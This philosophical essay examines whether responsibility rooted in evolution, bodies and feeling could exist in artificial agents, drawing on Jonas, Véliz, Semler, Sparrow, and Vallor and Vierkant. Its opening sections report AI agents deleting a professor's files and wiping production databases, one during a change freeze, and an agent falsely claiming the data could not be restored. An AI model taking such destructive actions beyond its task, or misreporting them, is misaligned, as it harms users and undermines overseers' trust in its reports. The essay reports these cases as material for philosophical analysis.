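# Whether the evolutionary and bodily origin of human responsibility can be duplicated in artificial minds

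## What it means to ask whether machines could be responsible as humans are

Moral responsibility is the relation to one's own conduct that makes praise or blame for it fitting. Most adults have it, but infants, animals and machines are usually thought not to. Philosophers have argued for centuries about which capacities it requires, and for several decades some have asked whether a computer could have them. Human beings became responsible agents through evolution, living and feeling bodies, and an upbringing among people who praised and blamed them. Because an engineered system has no such past, some philosophers and scientists conclude that it could never be responsible in the way people are.

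In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, had deleted a year of lecture notes and the whole current syllabus of William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago. Claude had been asked to renumber some pages and was working as an agent, with tools that let it act on files directly. Its apology included the words "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Baude later recovered the files from an online storage service.

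If a teaching assistant had taken on the same job, deleted the same folder and written the same apology, Baude would probably have blamed the assistant a little, accepted the apology and expected more care next time. What could make blame fit the assistant and not the agent, when the damage and the apology are the same?

People who suffer losses caused by an AI agent tend to look beyond the agent for a remedy. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," the agent wrote, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, called it a tool "with flaws like every tool". Replit's chief executive announced stricter separation of databases, a better way to restore lost data and a mode in which the agent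 could only plan.

### Agents, patients and the senses of responsibility

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, because its interests count for their own sake. Baude and the assistant are both agents and patients, while a newborn child is only a patient. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could be an agent without being a patient, and several critics of machine responsibility tie the two together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro argue that computers cannot be punished because they cannot suffer, and that it makes no sense to hold them responsible.

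Moral responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as a capacity for intentional action, choice between alternatives and causal control over what follows, and finds it plausible that great apes have all three. But nonhuman animals largely lack moral cognition. A machine could likewise have free will by this definition without being morally responsible.

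Both the assistant and the agent are causally responsible for the loss, since each did what made the files disappear, but this settles little about moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. This person is a responsible adult with an excuse, and may have done nothing blameworthy on this occasion. A toddler who flips the switch has an exemption, because nobody can reasonably demand better of a toddler. The question about AI agents is whether they are exempt. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped the modern debate, thought that people regard an exempt being as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained", which describes Replit's response to its agent fairly well.

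Even among beings that are not exempt, "responsible" may have more than one meaning. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguished three senses, and Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, argued that each requires different capacities. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the senses differ in whether they evaluate an agent's character, judgment, or regard for others.

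Someone is responsible for an act in the attributability sense when the act expresses their own character or values. If the assistant habitually skims instructions, the deletion is typical of them, and it is fair to call the person careless. An AI model can also have steady tendencies, such as guessing when it could have checked. It is unclear whether such tendencies amount to a character, and whether they belong to the model or to the people who trained it.

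An agent is responsible in the sense of being answerable when others can ask it to justify an act and it can give its reasons. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be seeking an explanation, as the philosopher Angela Smith points out, while someone who asks "Why did you delete my notes?" is seeking a justification. AI agents readily produce replies of the right form. In 2026 a coding agent destroyed the database and backups of PocketOS, a service for car rental firms, in nine seconds. When the founder asked why, the agent replied, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, "I violated every principle I was given", and added that it had guessed instead of verifying. Such a reply counts towards answerability only if it reports what actually guided the act, and a fluent confession is weak evidence that it does. The Replit agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would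 not work, but Lemkin then restored it by hand. One false account does not disqualify an agent, since people also misreport their reasons, but it does mean that the wording of an apology cannot settle whether the agent is answerable.

Accountability is the sense of responsibility in which an agent can deserve blame, sanction or praise. Gary Watson, who first contrasted it with attributability, observed that holding an agent accountable exposes it to adverse treatment, and so raises questions of fairness that judging its character does not. The assistant can feel guilt, lose some of Baude's trust and mind losing it. It is much less clear what would count as a sanction for Claude.

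Replying to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) rejects the threefold division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, with accountability being answerability where someone has broken an obligation to others. Part of the dispute concerns a mother who still loves a son she knows to be a serial killer. Shoemaker holds that her love reveals who she is but that she has no reasons to offer for it, so it is attributable to her without her being answerable for it. Smith replies that their shared past does give her reasons, since a woman who had given the boy up at birth would presumably not feel the same love. If Shoemaker is right, an AI agent might be responsible in one sense and not in the others, as he thinks some people with dementia or psychopathy are. Smith's view rules out this kind of partial responsibility.

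### How deep learning makes an agent

The agents in these incidents were produced by deep learning, in which nobody writes the program line by line. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that together turn an input into an output. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the outputs are worthless. A training program measures the error in the outputs, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce it, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. Repeating this step an enormous number of times is called gradient descent. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of text in mostly human-written documents. Further training then strengthens the replies and actions that human raters or automatic checks score highly. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not set the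 weights by hand. Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the finished system uses.

### The origin argument

No single author sets out the whole argument from origins. Put together from the writers who hold its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Human responsibility rests on capacities that evolution, living bodies and social life produced.
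2. That history, or something that only that history can produce, is necessary for responsibility of this kind.
3. Systems trained by deep learning lack it, and nobody can give it to them.
4. Such systems can therefore have at most a different variant of responsibility.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives a recent version of the bodily part of premise 1. It argues that people can enforce rules on one another because they are roughly equal in power and share motives rooted in their biological "hardware", such as the aversion to losing status, liberty or physical integrity. This bears mainly on accountability, where sanctions apply. On the social part, Manuel Vargas justifies praise and blame by their power to foster moral agency, which would mean that blame helps to develop the agency needed to deserve it.

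Premise 3 contains two claims: that present systems lack what is needed, and that no engineer could supply it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on legal personality, states that consciousness, empathy and moral reasoning "are not emergent properties of computation". The same sentence adds that we do not yet understand these things even in ourselves, but then it is hard to see how anyone could know that computation will never produce them. The article also leaves room for a machine that demonstrably experiences the world and feels obligation, so it supports the first claim much better than the second. Others take stronger positions. Bernd Stahl holds that computers cannot grasp the meaning of moral statements, because understanding them requires taking part in the form of life where they have meaning, and others hold that only living organisms could qualify at all.

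The conclusion refers to a different variant, and Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed one such variant in 2004. They compare artificial agents to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a morally good act, and its owner can correct it when it misbehaves, though nobody holds it morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders call such agents accountable but not responsible, and suggest modifying or deleting the ones that behave badly. The word "accountable" is misleading here, because correcting an agent in this way does not imply that the agent deserves it, as accountability in the sense defined above requires. *A Moral Agency Framework* rejects the proposal because it holds that moral agency and responsibility cannot exist without each other.

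### Two readings of premise 2

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which has two readings that are easily confused. On an instrumental reading, evolution and upbringing matter only because they gave human beings reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and change what they do because of them, along with whatever feelings that capacity draws on. Another way of acquiring the same capacities might do just as well. On a constitutive reading, this history is part of what responsibility is, so a being with the same capacities but without the right history would not be responsible in the human way.

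Susan Wolf's story of JoJo fits the instrumental reading. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to be a contented tyrant himself. Wolf doubts that it is fair to hold him responsible. His upbringing matters only because it left him unable to see that torture is wrong, so the same doubt would apply to anyone with that inability, however they acquired it.

The constitutive reading can draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who require that the psychological process behind an act respond to reasons and be the agent's own. In their view, whether the process is the agent's own depends partly on how the agent came to have it. Responsibility therefore has a historical condition, in addition to any conditions on the agent's present values and capacities. But this condition concerns the individual's past, and it includes no requirement about natural selection or a body. Anyone who bases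 the origin argument on it has to explain why it should cover events before the individual's birth.

Gudmunsen's position in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) does not quite fit either reading. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must have intentions, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. Origin matters on this view because design usually destroys autonomy. This is close to the manipulation analogy, which compares a designed agent to a human being whose values other people implanted. Yet Gudmunsen concludes that artificial agents could evolve into moral agents, and that some special kinds of design might also leave autonomy intact. One can therefore accept a historical condition and still think that a machine could meet it.

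### What "the same kind" could mean

Whether a machine's responsibility would be of the same kind as ours depends on whether responsibility is a functional kind or a historical one. Members of a functional kind belong to it because of what they do, while members of a historical kind, such as a species, belong to it because of shared descent. An animal on another planet that matched a tiger in every detail would not be a tiger, because it would have no tiger ancestors. If "wing" names a functional kind, a limb for powered flight, then birds and bats have wings in the same sense. If it names a historical kind, their wings are different things, because the last common ancestor of birds and bats was a four-legged animal without wings, and birds later evolved wings with feathers while bats evolved wings of skin stretched between long fingers.

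If responsibility is a functional kind, defined by what its members can do, a machine could be responsible despite its different construction and origin, just as bats can fly though their wings evolved separately from those of birds. If it is a historical kind, defined by descent, no engineering could make a machine responsible. Everyday practice gives some support to the functional view, because we exempt infants from responsibility for what they cannot yet do, even though they share adults' evolutionary history and have living bodies. A defender of the historical view can consistently reply that descent is necessary but not sufficient, but must still explain why it is necessary.

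Bird and bat wings also show that shared descent can be partial. The wings evolved separately, but from forelimbs with the same bones, inherited from a common ancestor. A language model isn't biologically related to humans, but some of its behavior descends from theirs because it was trained on what people have written about promises, guilt and excuses. Whether that descent is enough depends on which part of the history of human responsibility the origin argument treats as essential.

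### Three routes to duplication, and the evidence for each premise

In a 1980 passage about thinking machines, which Gudmunsen reprints, the philosopher John Searle wrote, "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." Searle denied that running the right program could be enough for understanding, but allowed that materials quite unlike ours might produce a mind, and called this an empirical question. Applied to responsibility, his remark suggests that a machine could be made responsible by duplicating the causes of human responsibility, and leaves open the possibility of other ways.

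Engineers could repeat the evolutionary process by letting artificial agents reproduce, vary and compete in a shared environment until moral capacities appeared, which is the route Gudmunsen favours. They could also build those capacities directly. Researchers in machine ethics, among them Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, want systems that weigh the effects of their behaviour on sentient beings and choose accordingly, however those systems originated. A third route is to pass the capacities on by training a system on the record of people giving reasons, blaming, apologising and forgiving. Training today's language models already does some of this, though their makers mostly had other aims. Only the first route reproduces anything like natural selection, so a strict enough version of the constitutive reading would rule out the other two, whatever they achieved.

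The premises require different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is a claim about natural history and human development, so it can be tested by studies of animals, children and patients. These studies can show how people acquired their moral capacities and which of them depend on feeling, but not that nothing else could produce the same capacities. Premise 2 would therefore remain open even if premise 1 were fully established.

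On the instrumental reading, experiments could test premise 2, because an artificial agent that acquired the capacities by another route would refute it. On the constitutive reading, no conduct by a machine could count against the premise, so philosophers have to assess it through argument and through thought experiments that hold an agent's present capacities fixed while changing its past. Surveys of how people assign blame are less useful because they record what people think. That bears directly on what responsibility is only if, as R. Jay Wallace holds, the facts about responsibility depend in some way on our practices of holding one another responsible.

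Premise 3 is about engineering. Assessing it requires comparing gradient descent with natural selection, running experiments that evolve cooperation and bodily needs in artificial agents, and closely studying what trained systems do when moral reasons are at stake. The most useful evidence about the conclusion may come from existing practice, since courts and customers already hold companies responsible even though companies have no bodies of their own and no childhoods.

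## Arguments that responsibility needs a living body

Philosophers who tie responsibility to life disagree about which feature of living things matters. Some point to an organism's constant need to keep itself going, and others to its capacity to feel. A third group thinks that only organisms have reasons of their own, and a fourth thinks that responsible agents must have something to lose when others blame them. Anyone trying to duplicate responsibility in a machine would need to know which of these features is essential, because a machine might have one without the others.

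### Jonas on need, purpose and obligation

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas developed this kind of argument over two books. *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) finds purpose and value in the way organisms stay alive, and *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984 in English) argues from that value to obligation.

Jonas begins with metabolism. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism has to constantly replace its own. *Cognition from life* explains that the organism is no longer alive if this flow of matter stops. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom" because an organism is free of any particular atoms but never stops needing new ones. In a passage that *The body social* quotes, its existence is therefore "its own concern, its own continuous achievement".

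Jonas moves from metabolism to purpose. *Psychosomatic medicine and the philosophy of life* explains his reasoning that an organism's activity has an aim because what it does now serves its existence a moment later. An organism with that aim treats its own continuation as good, so value exists wherever there is life and does not depend on human judgment. For example, sugar is good for a bacterium and strong acid is bad for it.

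Jonas argues that a goal-seeking machine differs from an organism because its purposes come from someone else and achieving them does nothing to keep the machine in existence. A guided missile, for example, destroys itself when it hits its target. Di Paolo, in the review *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*, accepts this contrast but points out that animals value many things besides staying alive, including sex and the care of their young. Jonas never settles whether all such values derive from metabolism. If some do not, a machine that does not metabolise might also have purposes of its own.

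A chemist could also object that metabolism is only a self-sustaining reaction, and that "concern" is a figure of speech. Jonas answers that we are organisms and know need from the inside. Since evolution connects us to every other living thing, he thinks it would be arbitrary to suppose that inner life began with us. As Di Paolo puts it, "a disembodied god may still harbour doubts". The inference is fairly persuasive for a dog but much less so for a bacterium, whose resemblance to us is mostly chemical.

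The most contested step in Jonas's argument is the one from value to obligation. According to Chernilo's chapter *Responsibility*, Jonas reasons that living things value their own continuation independently of human opinion, so this value is objective, and that whatever is good in this way ought to exist. Many philosophers since David Hume have denied that facts alone can establish what ought to be. A cholera bacterium, for example, has as much of a stake in surviving as any other cell, but a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to kill it does nothing wrong. To derive anyone's duties from the bacterium's purposes, Jonas needs a further principle about whose purposes count and how much.

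Jonas saw that he needed an extra premise, so he proposed as an axiom that a world containing purposes is better than a world without any. He argued that people who deny this contradict themselves, since they have a purpose in denying it. But someone can care about winning an argument against Jonas without thinking that purposes in general are good. Chernilo, who is broadly sympathetic, finds something "rather naive, indeed troubling" in Jonas's direct appeal to nature.

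Responsibility is the last step in Jonas's argument. Human beings can look beyond their own interests and have acquired the power to ruin the conditions of life on Earth. For Jonas, this power makes them responsible, above all for leaving a world in which people can still live fully human lives. If the argument works, it explains why we are responsible *for* living things. It explains much less about who can bear responsibility, because human beings qualify through their power and breadth of view, not directly through their metabolism. An AI system that ran a power grid would also have great power over living things. To exclude it, a follower of Jonas would have to add that only a being with needs can understand what need means to others.

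### Feeling, empathy and moral zombies

Steve Torrance's *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* (2005) describes a position that draws a fundamental divide between organisms and "mere" machines and holds that only organisms can have moral status in their own right. The position also holds that only beings that feel can be proper objects of moral concern or moral appraisal, and that only organisms can feel. On this view, a moral agent must also be a moral patient, because a being must be able to feel both to be wronged and to do wrong.

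Torrance's longer 2008 paper, *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, renamed this the "organic view" and made the link to agency more explicit. On this view, moral agency requires what he calls empathic rationality, a kind of reasoning that takes in how things feel to others. A system without sentience, the capacity to feel, could not reason this way, however well it processed information.

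Torrance sets out the view without fully endorsing it. He wrote in 2005 that it "may well be wrong" and in 2008 that it "may not be correct", and asked only that people working on machine ethics take it seriously. He also raised a difficulty for it. If the owners of a ski resort let a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open, and it opens a dangerous one, we may be inclined to hold the computer accountable in some way that we would never apply to a faulty cable car, even though neither has interests of its own.

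The view also leaves room for engineering, since it covers organisms "whether naturally-occurring or artificially synthesized". A laboratory that built a living, feeling creature would have built a possible moral agent. Torrance adds that if engineers made an artificial system that truly maintained and re-created itself, it would no longer clearly be a machine rather than an organism. This protects the view from counterexamples but also weakens it. If every machine that met the conditions for moral agency counted as an organism, "no machine can be a moral agent" would not limit what people can make.

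Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency requires feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and apologise without feeling anything. Véliz thinks it could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but that the idea of it being a moral agent is incoherent.

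On this argument, a being that has never felt pleasure or pain does not care about anything, so what we call its values are only a list of items with numerical weights. Because moral reasons are considerations that matter to an agent, such a being has none. If someone tells a moral zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her, it may step off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. People who respond to that reason draw on their own experience of pain. They must know what some pain is like, but they need not have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

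Véliz wrote that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This part of the case is dated, because today's language models often change their plans when a user explains that a plan would hurt someone, and they refuse some requests. But the argument does not depend on that claim. Véliz could grant that the models behave as if persuaded and still say that they process sentences about pain without knowing what pain is.

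One of Tollon's two arguments against the organic view in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (2019) rests on the problem of other minds. Tollon argues that it is unsound to make inner states a condition of moral agency, because nobody can observe another being's feelings directly. This shows that feeling would be hard to use as a test, but it could still be necessary for moral agency. We also have better evidence that other people have feelings, because they share our kind of body and nervous system, while a language model has learned to talk about feelings from people who have them.

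Tollon's other objection is more damaging. He denies that moral agents must be moral patients, so showing that machines cannot be patients would not show that they cannot be agents. The organic view needs an independent reason to think that agency requires patiency, and its main candidate is empathic rationality. The dispute therefore depends on whether moral agency requires any capacity that is impossible without feeling.

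### Semler's robot without consciousness

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks whether a team could build a robot that is a moral agent if they could give it any ability except phenomenal consciousness. There would be nothing it is like to be this robot, but it could still have access consciousness, in which information is available for memory, reasoning and the control of action. Semler examines, one at a time, four capacities that a moral agent would need.

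Action comes first, in the demanding sense of acting on beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without feeling anything in particular. Desires may not require a feeling either, though this is less obvious because wanting something often involves one. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may feel nothing in particular, and on the most popular theory, a desire is whatever works together with beliefs to produce action.

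The robot would also need moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. It could not know pain from experience, but Semler points out that we think about other people's pain using a third-person concept, not our own pain. This concept includes the facts that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is usually wrong. A blind person who has never seen red still has a concept of red, though an incomplete one. The robot's concept of pain would be incomplete in the same way, but Semler thinks it would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

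In this account, an agent is responsive to moral reasons if it notices the morally relevant features of a situation, treats them as counting for or against an action, and can change its decision because of them. Suppose a robot's quickest way home would injure a bystander. The robot could learn about the bystander from a camera or from being told, count the injury against that route, and take the longer one. Véliz objects that a moral agent must *feel* the pull of a reason. Semler replies that people often do the right thing when they feel no pull, or when their feelings pull the other way, and that we do not then call them unresponsive to reasons.

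The last capacity is moral understanding. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, which holds that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in their own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. These are all reasoning abilities, and none obviously requires feeling. We also don't seem to rely on feeling when we judge that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, since nobody knows what an octopus's suffering is like.

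Semler admits that these examples have a weakness, because the people in them lack a particular experience but have many others. Véliz claimed that an agent needs some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, from which it can extend its understanding to unfamiliar cases, and an example of a conscious person cannot refute that. Semler calls her own conclusion partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, but says that it at least shifts the burden of proof. Defenders of the consciousness requirement have to explain what a first experience of pain adds to a thorough knowledge of it.

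One argument concerns motivation. Véliz follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that sentiments must do so. Semler replies that the robot would have desires in the functional sense, which could include a desire for other people to be well off. With no pleasures of its own to pursue, it might even be less selfish than we are. Véliz and Semler therefore disagree about what it takes to value something. The robot can value people if valuing is a lasting disposition to protect a thing and give up other things for it. It can't if valuing must involve a feeling, but assuming that comes close to assuming what Véliz set out to prove. Both writers also discuss psychopaths, who feel little for their victims, and the clinical evidence about them matters more here than further definitions.

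Some philosophers reject the idea of zombies because they think feeling consists in a certain organisation of functions. They cannot accept Semler's robot if it is meant to do everything a person does. But their view does not support the organic view either, since it implies that a machine with the whole organisation would feel. Whether anything except living tissue could support that organisation is still an open question, more for science than for thought experiments.

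Semler concedes that her argument will not persuade those who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, treat emotion as part of responsibility. For them, being responsible partly means being a fitting target of resentment and gratitude and being able to respond with guilt. Her argument is stronger for answerability than for accountability, where this concession matters most.

### Reasons of one's own

Two biologists trace the difference further back, to what makes something an agent at all. Kevin Mitchell, a neurogeneticist, argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that organisms acted for reasons long before any of them could think about those reasons. A bacterium swims towards food in response to a chemical signal, which means something to it because its ancestors survived by responding that way. As nervous systems evolved, animals became able to weigh several such signals, remember past events and choose among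 possible actions. Humans can also think about their reasons and revise them. According to Mitchell, the reasons at each stage belong to the whole organism, and its behaviour cannot be explained by its parts alone.

Mitchell leaves open the possibility of artificial agents. The book ends by discussing them, and he treats evolution as a source of lessons for building them. He thinks that current AI systems lack the kind of agency animals have, and that a system would be more likely to acquire it by acting in a world and learning from the results than by absorbing data passively.

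In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), the evolutionary biologist Johannes Jaeger gives three differences between organisms and algorithms. First, organisms manufacture themselves and so set their own goals, while an algorithm receives its goal, the target function, from outside. Second, organisms have no separation between the physical and the symbolic, whereas computers are designed so that the same software can run on different hardware. Third, organisms live in a "large world" where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms work in a small world of well-defined ones. Jaeger concludes that true agency is extremely unlikely to emerge within the present algorithmic approach to AI. This leaves open what other kinds of artificial system could do.

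The third difference is the easiest to dispute. AI agents now complete many of the loosely specified tasks people give them. Claude misjudged what mattered in such a task when it deleted Baude's files, but human assistants make that kind of mistake too.

The first difference needs qualifying, because organisms also have goals that something else gave them. No animal chose to be hungry. Jaeger can reply that natural selection is not a designer with purposes, and that an animal's hunger helps keep it alive. A language model's training gives it no comparable part in its own upkeep. Technicians maintain the computers it runs on, usually regardless of how well it handled the last request.

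Even if Jaeger is right about this, having reasons of one's own is far from enough to make an agent responsible. Bacteria have such reasons in Mitchell's sense, but nobody holds them morally responsible for cholera. Self-maintenance could therefore be at most one condition among several, and it isn't obvious why moral agency should require it. Moral reasons often conflict with self-preservation. Someone who drowns while saving a stranger's child acts on a reason that is fully their own, though it did nothing to keep them alive. Mitchell and Jaeger could reply that such a reason developed, over evolution and a lifetime, from simpler ones that did aid survival. That history is plausible, but it doesn't show that moral concern could have no other source. Gudmunsen's evolved artificial agents would test how much the biology matters.

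### Punishment and life history

The remaining arguments concern what happens after an agent does wrong. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has reasons for the attack. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, a court would try the pilot for a war crime.

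Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The more the aircraft makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the people who built it or sent it. Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. If engineers gave it the capacity to suffer, it would deserve the same protection as the soldiers it was meant to replace, so sending it instead would have little moral point. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since justice in war requires that someone be responsible for each death. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and regards Sparrow's version as the most fully developed.

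Critics have replied that armies could discipline robots by other means, and that the laws of war aim more to prevent atrocities than to make wrongdoers suffer. Both points may be true, but they don't make the robot accountable. Retraining an aircraft to spare prisoners is a good idea for the same reason as repairing a faulty bomb sight. Retraining treats the aircraft as something to be managed, in Strawson's phrase, and implies nothing about what the aircraft deserves.

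Tollon instead separates responsibility from punishment, and holds that a machine could be responsible whether or not anyone could punish it. This has some plausibility, since a murderer who dies at the scene is beyond punishment but still guilty. Sparrow might answer that the murderer was at least the kind of being that could be punished. That answer makes the capacity to suffer a condition of accountability, but it does not show that attributability or answerability requires it.

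Fourteen years later, Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) made an argument that does not depend on punishment. In its example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment he would probably live another ten years, in poorer health. Without it he would most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its advice and sleeps well that night. Sparrow contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage repayments, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow argues that Brian and Charles behave sensibly but Adam's reasoning is shallow, and that any remorse Adam later feels will be about his own decision, not the app's.

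Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma is always a problem for a particular person. Nobody can take over Adam's decision the way anyone could do Brian's sum for him. The example supports this well, but it does less to show that machines cannot be moral, because Adam would be just as shallow if he obeyed a wise aunt without thinking. The decision was his, so neither the app nor any other adviser could relieve him of responsibility for it. Whether a machine could face a dilemma of its own is a separate question.

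The paper also claims that moral advice carries weight partly because of the adviser's own life. Someone who once had to decide about a dying parent can help Adam in a way that a textbook cannot, and Adam judges their sincerity partly by their face and bearing. An app has no such experience. This difference is real, but it concerns moral authority, which many responsible people lack. An eighteen-year-old with no experience of grief can offer Adam little advice but is still fully answerable for breaking a promise to him.

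### Unequal vulnerability

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, connect responsibility to a broader kind of exposure than punishment. They think it is a mistake to emphasize knowledge and control, as many writers on AI do in worrying that a "responsibility gap" opens when nobody could foresee or control what a learning system did. Psychology experiments suggest that people, too, often do not know why they acted and make up reasons when asked, yet we still hold one another responsible.

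One defence of blame draws on Vargas's idea that it fosters moral agency, and on related work by the philosopher Victoria McGeer. On this view, responsible agency is a skill that needs constant upkeep, which other people's resentment and gratitude provide. Blame may therefore be justified even when the agent could not have done better at the time, as long as it helps the agent do better later. But blame can only help an agent that is open to it, and in people this openness takes the form of shame, remorse and the fear of losing others' trust.

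In one medical example, a clinician misses a diagnosis and the patient is permanently disabled. The clinician may never find out why she made the mistake, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it, and his distress may make her more careful. In a second version, an autonomous system makes the diagnosis, and a team of professionals who never meet patients checks samples of its results. Nobody clearly owes this patient an answer. If one doctor had invented, built and deployed the system alone, that doctor would owe him an answer, even without understanding the error any better. Vallor and Vierkant infer that the second version lacks someone whom the patient trusted and who is exposed to the patient's response. They call this lack the vulnerability gap.

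One cause of the gap concerns the machine. The other is that large organisations divide work among so many people that none of them stands in the right relation to the person harmed. An airline desk agent may be emotionally exposed to a stranded passenger's anger, but had no part in cancelling the flight and can do nothing about it. This also happens in companies and bureaucracies without any AI, though Vallor and Vierkant think automation is making it worse. An organisation could narrow this part of the gap by giving a named person the duty to answer and the power to put things right.

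The other cause is that software, in their view, cannot be vulnerable. They reject the suggestion, which they attribute to Dane Gogoshin, that a machine could be responsible simply by reliably conforming to moral norms. They argue that engineers can improve a system's behaviour without making it responsible, just as people can steer an asteroid away from the Earth without making it responsible for where it goes. To have the skill of responsible agency, a system would have to understand the norms and the reasons behind other people's reactions.

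Much of this depends on the claim that machines lack understanding, which Semler disputes. If she is right, and a system could understand a victim's complaint, accept it and change its conduct as a result, blame would have some of the same effect on the machine as it has on the clinician. The two cases would still differ, because the clinician stands to lose her reputation, income and confidence, and the patient knows it. Claude's apology to Baude had the right words, but it is hard to name anything Claude risked by making it.

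It is less clear that this difference excludes machines from responsibility. Vallor and Vierkant themselves say that even if something else could motivate good conduct, moral exchanges between people who can hurt each other would still matter, because they build trust and solidarity. That gives society a strong reason not to hand decisions to agents with nothing to lose, but the reason would hold even if those agents were responsible, much as people have reason to fear a powerful official who is immune to criticism.

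### Evolution, body, feeling or something at stake

None of these arguments strictly requires evolution by natural selection. Jonas uses evolution to extend inner life from human beings to other organisms, but he requires metabolism, which a cell assembled in a laboratory would have from its first day. Torrance explicitly allows for synthesised organisms. Mitchell comes closest to requiring evolution, since he holds that a signal has meaning for a bacterium because of what happened to its ancestors, but he does not rule out artificial agents. The history that matters in Sparrow (2021) is a person's own life, which begins at birth.

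Jonas and Jaeger treat a living body as essential because both require a thing that continually produces itself. The other arguments require a body only indirectly. The organic view holds that feeling depends on a body, while Véliz says only that it might. If someone showed that a machine without metabolism could feel, the organic view would lose its fourth part, but Véliz's argument would survive and apply to fewer machines. Sparrow's argument about punishment would also apply to fewer machines, because it requires suffering, whatever the sufferer is made of.

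Vallor and Vierkant's position is harder to classify. They describe vulnerability in terms of moral emotion, but several of the clinician's vulnerabilities, such as her legal exposure and professional standing, are social facts about what she can lose. An artificial agent could in principle have something to lose in this weaker sense, such as permissions or resources it needs to pursue its goals. Researchers have already built simple machines that must keep internal variables within limits to continue functioning. If having something to lose is enough, engineers can supply it. If the agent must also mind losing it, the arguments from need and from vulnerability both become versions of the argument from feeling, and they leave open the same question of what feeling contributes that the right dispositions could not.

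## Thought experiments about implanted and designed characters

If engineers built a machine that could feel, cared what others thought of it and had something to lose, it would meet most of the demands that Véliz, Sparrow, and Vallor and Vierkant make. Some philosophers would still refuse to hold it responsible because of how it came to have these traits. Thought experiments can test this view because we can stipulate that two agents are alike now and differ only in their pasts. If we still judge the two differently after thinking it over, that is some evidence that history matters in its own right.

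Most of these thought experiments come from a dispute about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Compatibilists think that people could be responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it. Few of the philosophers who devised the thought experiments were thinking about machines, but a designed machine would also have a character that someone installed on purpose.

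### People whose values someone replaced

*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) reprints Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth, two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann but cannot persuade her. He hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann, loves it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

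Mele judges that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself by her own values, and that Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, he concludes that autonomy depends partly on the past. But the dean has also wronged Beth, and readers who sympathize with her over that can easily mistake their sympathy for a judgment about whether she is responsible for what she does now.

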